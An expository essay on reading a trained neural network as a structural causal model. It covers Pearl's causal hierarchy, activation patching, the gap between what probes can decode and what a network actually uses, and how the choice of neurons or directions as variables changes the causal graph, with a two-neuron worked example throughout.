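# What is gained and lost by treating a trained neural network as a structural causal model

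## Structural causal models and how a network is written as one

A structural causal model describes a system with a set of variables, an equation for each variable the model explains, and a rule for what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. Economists and epidemiologists use these models to tell causes from correlations, and philosophers use them to work out what causal claims mean. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the framework much of its present form.

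A trained neural network is a long calculation in which each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer produces the output. Every step is known arithmetic, so the calculation looks like a ready-made structural causal model, with the intermediate numbers as variables and the arithmetic as equations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the workings of its parts, rely on this reading whenever they overwrite an internal value and watch what happens to the output. The reading makes causal claims about networks precise enough to test. It also requires choices that the network's code does not settle, and different choices can give different answers about what causes what in the same network.

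### Variables, equations and interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the formalism with a gas grill. The model has three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level, the flame and the meat take values from 0 to 3 (for the meat, from raw to well done), and the other variables are 0 or 1. The three variables on the left are endogenous, which means the model's equations determine their values. The values of the other four, the exogenous variables, come from outside the model. These variables are whether the gas is connected, where the knob stands, whether someone presses the igniter and whether there is meat on the grill. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, someone presses the igniter and the meat is on the grill, the equations give a gas level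 of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

A graph of the model has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left. The graph contains less information than the equations, because it shows that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter but not how. The grill model is acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows in its graph leads from a variable back to itself. In an acyclic model, the exogenous values determine the values of all the other variables.

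A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves all other equations as they were, so it can change only that variable and those downstream of it. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, so that the flame is low whatever the gas level. In the model, "Flame = 1" replaces the equation for the flame. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the flame does not appear in the equation for the gas. Turning the knob down to 1 would also have given a low flame and rare meat, but it would have lowered the gas level too.

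*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as four things: the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V, a set F with one function for each endogenous variable, and a probability distribution P(U) over the exogenous variables. Each function computes its variable from exogenous variables and from other endogenous ones, its "parents" in the graph. The functions are deterministic, so all randomness comes from P(U). An intervention that sets X to the value x is usually written do(X = x).

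### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts the questions we can ask of a structural causal model into three levels. Association concerns what we can infer about other variables from an observation. Intervention concerns what would happen if we set a variable. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened on a particular occasion if a variable had been different, given what did happen.

Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented drug to show how much the answers can differ. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug when they see a certain symptom, which only resistant patients show in this population.

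The drug does harm on average, although 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated patients. The drug looks excellent in these figures because the treated group includes many people with resistance. If a health official gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everybody, 40% would. The counterfactual question is how many of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug, and the answer is about 2%.

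*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives three steps for reaching answers of this last kind. The first, which Pearl calls abduction, is to infer the exogenous values from what happened. An untreated patient who died is very unlikely to have been resistant, so the probability of resistance drops from 25% to about 2%. The second step is to intervene, here by replacing the equation for treatment with the constant "treated". The third is to recompute the remaining variables with the inferred exogenous values. Treated patients survive exactly when they are resistant, so the probability that this patient would have survived with treatment is also about 2%. Skipping the first step would give 25%, which is the right figure for a patient about whom nothing is known.

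The same article gives a neater example of why facts about interventions do not settle counterfactuals. A fire needs both oxygen and a struck match. One fair coin decides whether there is oxygen, and another decides whether someone strikes a match. Striking a match by intervention produces fire half the time, whether the coins are independent or the second always copies the first. Now suppose there is no fire. If the coins are independent, the probability that there would have been a fire had someone struck a match is 1/3, because the absence of fire is evidence that oxygen may be missing. If the second coin copies the first, the probability is 0, because the absence of fire means that both were missing. The two cases differ only in the joint distribution of the exogenous variables, which here are the coins.

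The philosopher James Woodward's interventionism offers a reason to count the result of setting a variable as causation. On this view, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y in some background circumstances. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, gives the example of tickling, which causes laughter because tickling someone would change whether they laugh, at least if they are neither furious nor comatose. Nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention, but it has to be surgical, meaning that it can change Y only by way of X. The condition is easy to meet, since one intervention in one set of circumstances is enough. Anything that can take at least two values qualifies as a variable, which Franklin-Hall regards as the theory's main weakness. Pearl's position is slightly different, in that he takes the equations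 to describe a process in nature, which experiments investigate but do not define.

### The forward pass as a set of equations

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, usually adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The neuron's output is called its activation. "Activation" can also mean the vector of numbers that a layer or another part of the network computes on a given input. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output.

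A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The forward pass estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A separate procedure then picks one token, often by a random draw from those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the forward pass of a small network as

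H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2).

X is the input and the only exogenous variable. H1 and H2 are the activations of two successive layers, Y is the output, and all three are endogenous. The functions f1, f2 and f3 contain the weights. The network has no internal randomness, so a given input under a given intervention always produces the same activations and output. The only randomness comes from the researcher drawing inputs from a collection of test cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes that collection part of the model. A distribution over arithmetic prompts or over images of one kind, for example, represents the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain.

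This way of writing a network is now standard. Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) used it in *Neural Network Attributions* to measure the effect of inputs on outputs, and *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) applies it neuron by neuron, with the network's architecture as the graph. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that the equations define what it means to intervene on a calculation, but do not imply that the network has captured causes in the world. If a network predicts illness from symptoms, overwriting one of its neurons can help explain the prediction but not the illness.

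Authors differ even on how to treat the input. In *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), every variable has an equation, so there is no separate class of exogenous variables. An input variable's equation is an arbitrary constant, and feeding the network an input means overwriting that constant. Running a network on a prompt is therefore already an intervention. The two conventions give the same numbers for a single forward pass, and what follows treats inputs as exogenous.

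### A network with two neurons

A very small network, with weights chosen by hand, is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and one hidden layer of two neurons. From here on, H1 and H2 stand for these two neurons and no longer for two layers:

- H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- Y = H1 + H2
- Z = H1 − H2

H1 is positive only when the first input is larger, and H2 only when the second is, so at most one of them is active on any input. The output Y is therefore the absolute difference between the inputs, and Z is the signed difference. Geiger and colleagues use the same pair of neurons in a slightly larger network, with a third neuron that computes x1 + x2. For positive inputs, half the sum of the three activations is the larger input.

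On the input (3, 1), the activations are H1 = 2 and H2 = 0, and the outputs Y and Z are both 2. A hard intervention that sets H1 to 0 leaves H2 at 0, because H1 does not appear in the equation for H2. Both outputs fall to 0, so H1 is a cause of Y and Z by the interventionist standard.

Pearl's levels give different answers here, as they did with the drug. Let the input be (3, 1) or (1, 3) with equal probability. If we observe that H1 is 0, we know that the input was (1, 3), so Y is certainly 2. If we instead set H1 to 0, we learn nothing about the input. Y drops to 0 if the input is (3, 1) and stays at 2 if it is (1, 3), so each value has probability one half. For a counterfactual, suppose that someone has recorded only the output Z = 2. Abduction gives the input (3, 1), and with H1 at 0, Y would have been 0. If they had recorded only Y = 2, both inputs would still be possible after abduction,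 and the best available answer is that Y would have been 0 or 2 with equal probability. A researcher who has kept the input can skip the inference and run the network again with H1 set to 0.

Most experiments on real networks use an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. This is a hard intervention that sets an activation to the value it takes on another input, rather than to a number the researcher picked in advance. Geiger and colleagues call the input of the modified run the "base" and the input that supplies the value the "source". The researcher runs the network on the base to see its normal output, runs it on the source and records the activation of interest, and then runs it on the base again with the recorded value in place.

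| Run | H1 | H2 | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Input (3, 1), H1 set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (6, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Input (1, 4) | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Base (3, 1), H1 from source (6, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Base (3, 1), H1 from source (1, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base (3, 1), H1 and H2 from source (1, 4) | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

With (6, 2) as the source, the patched run gives the source's outputs, though only one neuron has changed. With (1, 4) as the source, patching H1 alone has the same effect as setting H1 to 0, and the outputs match neither the base's nor the source's. Patching both neurons must give the source's outputs, because the inputs reach Y and Z only through these two neurons.

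Researchers use such runs in two ways, one of which is to test a hypothesis about the algorithm inside a network. A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, then adds the third to their sum. On the input (1, 3, 5) the intermediate sum should be 4, and on (4, 5, 6) it should be 9. If some neuron holds that sum, copying its value from the second run into the first should change the output from 9 to 14, which is 9 + 5. An output of 14 would be some evidence for the hypothesis. If the network's output matches the algorithm's under all such interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

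The other use is to measure how much a part contributes to a behaviour. The researcher takes a "clean" prompt, on which the network shows the behaviour, and a "corrupted" one, on which it does not, and copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. Asiaee gives the usual score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. In the two-neuron network, let Z be the behaviour, (3, 1) the clean input and (2, 2) the corrupted one. Z is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Copying H1 brings Z back to 2, a recovery of 1, and copying H2 recovers nothing. With (1, 3) as the clean input the result is the reverse: H2 recovers everything and H1 nothing. A recovery score therefore belongs to a neuron together with a choice of inputs, and a researcher who reports it for the neuron alone has left out half of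 the measurement.

### What the equations leave open

The four equations describe the two-neuron network completely, but using them as a causal model still requires decisions, the first of which is what the variables should be. The example has one variable per neuron, while Asiaee's general scheme has one per layer, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also treats attention patterns as variables. These are the weights by which a language model's layers combine information from different tokens. One could equally describe the hidden layer by the sum and difference of its two activations. Interventionism does little to narrow the choice, since all of these can take more than one value.

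A structural causal model doesn't include every cause as a variable. The grill's flame needs oxygen, but oxygen appears in none of the grill's equations because whoever wrote them assumed there would be enough. Similarly, a network's weights are constants inside the functions, so the model can't be used to work out what the output would have been after different training unless someone turns the weights into variables.

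A language model's forward pass is deterministic, but the text that a user reads depends on random draws, and the modeller has to decide whether and how to include the draws in the causal model. Each drawn token also becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a causal model with a single variable for "the text" would contain a loop.

The last decision is which interventions to allow. A hard intervention can set H1 to −5, a value that ReLU never produces, whereas an interchange intervention gives each neuron only values that it takes on some input. Geiger and colleagues also define soft interventions, which replace a variable's equation with another equation instead of a constant. The result of a test also depends on how often each intervention occurs. In one of Asiaee's examples, the experimenter compares a network with a simplified version of it by swapping a random selection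 of internal values in both. Swapping each value with probability 0.1 tests whether the two agree under mild disturbance. Raising the probability to 0.5 disturbs them much more, so the score supports a different claim about the same two models.

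## What known equations and exact interventions make possible

In most sciences that use structural causal models, researchers have to infer the equations from data and test them with imperfect experiments. A researcher studying a trained network already has the equations and can overwrite any number they produce. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this kind of research as having exact observations, perfectly repeatable experiments and interventions of arbitrary precision.

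Known equations and exact interventions seem to offer four advantages. Researchers do not need to infer the causal graph, hidden common causes cannot distort the results, counterfactuals about individual cases can be computed, and experiments can distinguish information the network uses from information it only contains. The first three almost always hold when the variables are neurons or other raw activations. They are weaker when the variables are concepts such as "refusal", which are usually what people want to know about.

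### The graph and the common causes

Inferring a causal graph from data is hard because different graphs can fit the same data equally well. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give the example of two normally distributed quantities, A with variance 1 and B with variance 2, whose covariance is 1. It could be that A causes B, with B equal to A plus independent noise of variance 1, or that B causes A, with A equal to half of B plus independent noise of variance 1/2. Both hypotheses imply the same joint distribution, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

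We can read the direction of a network's causal arrows from its code. Activations alone wouldn't settle it for the two-neuron network, because they fit H1 = Y − H2 as well as Y = H1 + H2. But the program computes the neurons first and then computes Y from them, so the arrows run from the neurons to Y.

This is a smaller gain than it sounds. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a whole language model could be written out as a single giant function, but that this would be useless for explaining its behaviour in a specific context. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall a much older argument from philosophy of mind that a scientist who could record and alter every neuron in a brain would still be far from explaining thought. Researchers have roughly that kind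 of access to neural networks. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the variables worth knowing about are generally not neurons or weights, and researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

The second advantage is that exact interventions remove confounding by hidden common causes. In the drug example, resistance influenced both who received the drug and who survived. A randomised trial breaks the link between resistance and treatment on average, over many patients. An edit to a network breaks such a link in every run, because the constant replaces the whole equation, including any influence from a common cause. Interventions on people rarely change only one thing. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a study that pays people to smoke. The participants will also take smoking breaks and carry lighters, and if some start exercising to protect their hearts, the study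 measures the combined effect of smoking and exercise.

The input is a very strong common cause in every network. Suppose the two-neuron network has a third output, W = H1, and the input is either (3, 1) or (1, 3). Then W is 2 when H2 is 0, and 0 when H2 is 2. The correlation is perfect, but H2 has no influence on W, so copying H2 from one run into the other does not change W.

The value of an edit depends on knowing which variable it changes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes an easy mistake to make in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture that most language models use. A Mamba layer returns its result in two parts, and the quantity of interest is their sum. One part alone differs from that sum by about 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. A researcher who records that part but edits the sum is working with two different variables, and the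 program gives no warning.

### Running the same case twice

A doctor who treats a patient never learns what would have happened to that patient without the treatment. Trials compare groups, so the answer for an individual remains a probability, like the 2% in the drug example. The uncertainty arises in abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps, because nobody can observe whether the patient was resistant.

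In a forward pass the exogenous variable is the input, which the researcher knows, so running the network again on the same input with one equation replaced shows exactly what it would have output under that change. This requires no probabilities and no assumptions about other inputs. Researchers can therefore measure the effect on each input and then average, whereas in medicine they can measure average effects but have to guess at individual ones. The result is exact only for the deterministic pass, since text that depends on random draws needs a further assumption about those draws.

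### What a probe finds and what the network uses

A probe is a small separate model, often a linear classifier, trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the property can be decoded from those activations. In the example above, a probe on H2 could predict W perfectly, although the network doesn't use H2 to compute W. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but this would not show that the pond represents the word.

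*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) compares probes with interventions in small transformers trained on nested brackets of many types. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. A linear probe recovered the nesting depth fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 between estimated and true depth, but deleting the probe's direction from the activations did not lower accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs from nearly 1 by 0.967, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on the link and that the decoded depth has little effect on behaviour.

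The paper's appendix complicates the second half of that conclusion. Removing the probes' directions from the vectors that determine the attention weights reduced attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. Whether the directions appeared unused or important therefore depended on where they were deleted.

Jiang gives a general reason to doubt findings that a value is "decodable but unused". After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations, and it did as well as the original. In one transformer, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000. Suppose a network stores a value twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still recover y. Whether performance drops depends on which copy the later layers use, so the size of the drop doesn't show whether they need y.

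Jiang then removed direction after direction until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with under 3% when Jiang removed equally large random sets of directions. Deleting a single direction had reduced one model's accuracy on one task by only 0.02%. Even the longer procedure can miss information the network stores nonlinearly.

An older experiment avoids this problem by swapping everything at one position. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes. The network has a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector that it uses to produce the count. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count from the vector for a shape's patch with over 90% accuracy. Replacing that entire vector with its counterpart from an image with a different count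 did not change the network's answer. The swap left no copy of the original information in that vector, though other vectors could still hold one.

Huang and Chang found the opposite in the middle layers. They ran the network on an image with two shapes and on a version with one of them erased. Copying the vector of the surviving shape from the first run into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, although that shape is in both images. Probes recovered the count poorly from these vectors. With three or four shapes, the patches moved the answer towards the other image's count but often fell short of it. The vectors seem to carry something that contributes to the count but isn't the count itself, which neither probing nor patching alone would have shown. Huang and Chang saw the pattern in all 20 or so image pairs they tried, but in only one trained network.

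In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 medical cases, 144 of them dangerous, to the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. The model flagged only 65 of the dangerous cases, though a probe on its activations ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. The researchers then tried to correct the 79 misses by editing activations. Clamping the 20 internal features most associated with danger corrected none of them. Their best steering vector corrected 19 but made 4 correct answers wrong.

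They read this as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. But the probe's score is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were dangerous. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of those were dangerous. A probe that detected only which group a case came from would score about 83%. The origin of a case is a common cause of the activations and the label, and probes, unlike interventions, don't protect against common causes.

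A probe can also succeed for a reason its users did not expect. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested the idea that a language model has "decided" once a probe can decode its final answer. They looked at moments just before a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, mentioned a wrong candidate on the way to a correct answer. Their probes identified the candidate it was about to mention 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, where guessing would give 18.6%. With another model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the upcoming candidate. Han and colleagues also attempted interventions, but these failed the study's validity checks, so it remained unclear when the model decides. Researchers can set any activation exactly, but they still have to work out which one to set.

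### Counterfactuals about neurons and about concepts

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain "largely unverifiable". This seems to contradict the point about reruns, and their own example shows why it need not. They ask three questions about refusal, one for each of Pearl's levels:

- Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses a request?
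- Does replacing those activations change how often it refuses?
- On a particular prompt that tricked the model into complying, what change to the activations would have made it refuse?

On the last question, they accept that a successful edit shows what would have happened on that forward pass, but not that it shows what would happen on other prompts or that it identifies the mechanism of refusal.

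The difficulty is in getting from activations to concepts. Joshi and colleagues distinguish raw activations from representations, which result from applying a further, often learned, function to them. The network's code gives equations for the raw activations, but there is no equation for "refusal" or "recognises that the request is harmful" until a researcher proposes which activations make up that concept. A question like "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the harm?" therefore has no definite answer until someone makes such a proposal, and different proposals can give different answers.

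The two-neuron network has the same problem on a small scale. Two researchers want to know what Y would have been on the input (3, 1) if the network had treated the second input as the larger one. One swaps the values of the two neurons, and Y stays at 2. The other copies both neurons' values from the input (1, 4), and Y becomes 3. Both results are exact counterfactuals about the neurons, but the researchers disagree about which one answers the question.

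Joshi and colleagues are too pessimistic about raw activations. They class necessity as a counterfactual claim, that the output on this input would have been different without a certain component, and say that it requires a structural model specifying what is held fixed. For a deterministic pass, the researcher has that model and can run it once more to see whether any stated edit changes the output. Their caution does fit the way researchers describe their findings, because an experiment on activations often becomes a claim about a concept in the write-up. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

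### What counts as setting a variable

Jørgensen and colleagues raise a deeper problem, one that concerns interventions as well as counterfactuals. In their invented dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5 and finds that A has changed too. Sofia tells him that he must also have intervened on A and should try again. When he finds an action that sets B to 5 without changing A, she takes this as proof that she was right.

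Her reply relies on a rule that sounds like the definition of an intervention. An action counts as an intervention on B if it gives B the intended value, leaves every other variable depending on its parents as the model specifies, and creates no new dependencies. Under this rule, an action counts as the intervention exactly when its outcome matches the model's prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that no experiment could then refute any causal model that fits the observational data. They work with causal Bayesian networks, which use conditional probabilities instead of equations, but they think the argument applies equally to structural causal models.

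They also prove that the circle is hard to avoid. Any rule that meets the following four requirements gives the same verdicts as Sofia's:

- If an action behaves like an intervention in the model, it is that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which others the modeller considers.
- An action that creates new dependencies is not an intervention.

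Each sounds reasonable, and a modeller who wants refutable models has to give up at least one.

Suppose that each unit of LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, adds 2 to a heart disease score and each unit of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, subtracts 1. A model that contains only total cholesterol can fit the observational data, and in Jørgensen and colleagues' version it predicts that the score rises by half a point per unit. But raising LDL by one unit raises total cholesterol by 1 and the score by 2. A defender of the model who follows Sofia's rule can say that this was not an intervention on total cholesterol alone, because the relation between cholesterol and disease changed too. Under a rule that counts the action as an intervention on total cholesterol, the experiment refutes the model.

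Edits to a network's code avoid this circularity for individual neurons. An edit sets H1 to 0 if the program stores 0 where the later layers read H1, and anyone can check this without looking at Y. A model in which Y ignores H1 would then fail the test. Jørgensen and colleagues also treat neural networks as an exception, because engineers built them to be causal models with a known structure. But since the equations are already known, experiments on single neurons can reveal little about them, and a researcher who got a result that contradicted the code would look for a bug.

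The circle can return for concepts. Suppose a researcher takes a direction in the activations to represent refusal and pushes the activations along it, but the model complies anyway. Perhaps refusal does not work as the researcher thought, or perhaps the push failed to set refusal. Someone who always chooses the second explanation is in Sofia's position. Basu and colleagues corrected none of the 79 misses by clamping features, and this result also has two possible explanations. The features may play no part in the model's judgement, or clamping them may not have amounted to setting "dangerous". Knowing exactly which numbers changed does not settle which explanation is right.

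Researchers can make the hypothesis falsifiable by committing in advance to an alignment map, the function that specifies which network states count as which values of the concept. An edit that produces one of those states then counts as setting the concept, regardless of its later effects. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that in most fields this only postpones the problem, since the lower-level interventions must be defined in terms of something lower still. In a neural network, the definitions can stop at the neurons. The remaining danger is that researchers keep adjusting the map until the hypothesis passes.

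### Causes or only arithmetic

One could object that none of this is about causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as mathematical objects, deterministic functions from inputs to outputs, and in mathematics nothing causes anything. For example, 2 and 3 do not cause 5. Y = H1 + H2 is arithmetically equivalent to H1 = Y − H2, so the arrow from H1 to Y must come from something other than the arithmetic.

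The asymmetry between H1 and Y comes from running the program. The computer stores a value for H1 and later uses it to compute Y. Changing the stored value in between changes Y, while changing Y afterwards does nothing to H1. Interventionism requires this asymmetry between a cause and its effect, and it belongs to the machine, or to the program as a description of what the machine does. Weights in a file that nobody runs have no such effects.

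Geiger, Harding and Icard go further and treat computational explanation in general as a kind of causal explanation. In their view, explaining a system by the algorithm it carries out means identifying what makes a difference to its behaviour and answering questions about what would happen if things were different. They point out that programmers already think this way when they look for the variable that caused a bug. Their notion of a computational model excludes purely mathematical definitions of a function, because these specify the output for each input without describing a process.

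They acknowledge that others, including Piccinini (2015) and Rusanen and Lappi (2016), reject the assumption. The two-neuron network suggests one reason somebody might. Y always equals the absolute difference between the inputs because ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) = |d| for every number d. This is a theorem, so no intervention on the network could make it false, but it explains something about the network that no list of patched runs would.

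The example shows that some good explanations of a computation are mathematical, but not that all of them are. Why Y was 2 on the input (3, 1) and which neuron was responsible are questions about one run, and the theorem does not cover H1's value or the effect of changing it. Experiments that overwrite activations address such questions, for which the causal reading of the arrows is sound.

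## Neurons or directions: the same network in different variables

The two-neuron network has arrows from H1 and H2 to its outputs because its model has one variable per neuron. One could instead describe the hidden layer by the sum and the difference of the two activations:

- S = H1 + H2
- D = H1 − H2

This description contains the same information, since H1 = (S + D)/2 and H2 = (S − D)/2. The outputs are Y = S and Z = D. Each neuron causes both outputs in the old variables, whereas in the new ones S alone causes Y and D alone causes Z.

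We can convert H1 and H2 into S and D and back again without losing information. If we plot the layer's state as a point, with H1 along one axis and H2 along the other, S and D measure the point's position along axes rotated by 45 degrees. Interpretability researchers call such an axis a direction, and many use directions instead of single neurons as their variables.

The two descriptions agree on every run of the network but differ on which edits change only one variable. All the runs below use the input (3, 1).

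| Edit | H1 | H2 | S | D | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| H1 set to 4, H2 unchanged | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| H2 set to 2, H1 unchanged | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| S set to 4, D unchanged | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| D set to 0, S unchanged | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Raising S from 2 to 4 while keeping D at 2 requires setting both neurons, H1 to 3 and H2 to 1. Raising H1 alone changes both S and D. A researcher who works with neurons would therefore count the first edit as two interventions and the second as one, while one who works with directions would count the first as one and the second as two.

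### One system with two causal graphs

The example is an instance of a general result. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes starts from people's height and weight. We can restate any claim about height and weight in terms of two stranger quantities, height plus weight and height minus weight. Spirtes then asks what happens to a causal model when we translate all of it into new variables, including its equations, graph and interventions.

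The worked example has two stationary particles at positions P1 and P2 on a line. The translated variables are K = 2P1 + P2 and L = P1 + 2P2. If P1 is 2 and P2 is 3, then K is 7 and L is 8. Moving only the first particle to 0 changes K to 3 and L to 6, so changing one old variable changes both new ones. Likewise, changing K alone requires moving both particles. Whether an action counts as an intervention on a single variable therefore depends on what the other variables are.

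Translation also affects which causal relations the data suggest. If the two positions vary independently and equally widely, K and L have a correlation of 0.8. Neither causes the other, and the positions are not a hidden common cause, because they describe the same state at the same moment. Most methods for inferring causal graphs from data rely on the causal Markov assumption, which implies that two variables with no causal connection are statistically independent, and K and L violate this assumption even though the positions satisfy it.

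Changing variables can even turn a simple causal graph into a loop. Suppose A causes B, with B equal to 3A plus noise. If we replace A and B with 2A + B and A + 2B, each new variable depends on the other once the system has reached equilibrium. In a network, this can happen if a researcher defines variables that mix activations from different layers, but not with directions within one layer, because the program computes the whole layer from the previous one.

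Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear structural equation models in general. These models have the form x = Bx + e, where x is the list of variables, B contains the strengths of their direct effects on each other, and e contains the outside influences. If T is a reversible linear translation and y = Tx, then

y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te,

which has the same form (after some rescaling, if a variable now appears in its own equation). A zero in B means a missing arrow, and the zeros of TBT⁻¹ are generally in different places, so the two graphs differ.

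The title alludes to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then, and "bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. Someone who grew up with these words would need a date to define "green", just as we need one to define "grue". Similarly, H1 can be described as a mixture of S and D, just as S can be described as a mixture of H1 and H2. Eberhardt takes Spirtes's result to suggest that there is no single correct set of causal variables, and asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose one.

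### Setting a sum without saying how

The translations so far have kept all the information, but a different problem arises when a researcher keeps S and ignores D. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this with total cholesterol, the sum of harmful LDL and protective HDL. In their invented population, each kind is either low or high, and total cholesterol is "medium" if exactly one is high.

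| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

A doctor who sets total cholesterol to medium may produce a risk of 10% or of 80%, depending on the method. With the frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume, the population's overall risk is about 48%, so the treatment could help a great deal or do serious harm. Among people who have medium cholesterol without treatment, the risk is about 61%, an average over the two kinds of people that doesn't match the risk from either method.

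Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value of the variable does not determine the values of the underlying causes. If asked what setting cholesterol to medium would do, we could honestly give the whole range of results, give an average weighted by how likely each method of setting it is, or say that we can't tell. A single figure with no warning would be misleading, but that is what a randomised trial produces. The trial uses one drug or diet, and its results don't show that another would have had the opposite effect.

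In their second example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total: 10% if it is low, 30% if it is medium and 80% if it is high. Setting the total to medium now gives a 30% risk by either method. But HDL also causes another disease, with a risk of 90% if HDL is high and 20% if it is low. The effect of the same manipulation on this disease is still ambiguous, because it depends on the method used.

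The sum in the two-neuron network behaves like this. Someone can carry out the instruction "set S to 4" in many ways, for example:

| H1 | H2 | S | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Y is always 4, but Z can be 4, −4 or 0. S is therefore an excellent variable for studying Y alone, but the instruction is incomplete for studying Z.

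Asking for S to change while everything else stays the same does not specify a single intervention, because "everything else" depends on the choice of variables. Spirtes illustrates this with two binary variables and a third that records whether they differ. If the two are equal, flipping either one while keeping the other makes them differ, and by symmetry neither choice is more natural. The same problem arises in the first table in this section. Starting from the input (3, 1), raising S to 4 gives Z = 2 if D stays fixed, Z = 0 if H1 stays fixed and Z = 4 if H2 stays fixed.

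This matters for steering, in which a researcher pushes a network's activations along a direction that represents a concept. A probe provides a formula for reading a value such as S from the activations, but the formula does not determine how to change them. By convention, researchers often make the smallest change that gives the desired reading, which here adds 1 to each neuron and leaves D unchanged.

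That convention depends on the units of the neurons. Suppose we double H1's activation by doubling its incoming weights, and halve its outgoing weights. The new network gives the same outputs as the old one on every input. But the smallest change that raises S from 2 to 4 now adds 0.8 to the first neuron and 1.6 to the second. Y is still 4 after this change, but Z is 0.8, whereas raising S to 4 in the original network gave a Z of 2.

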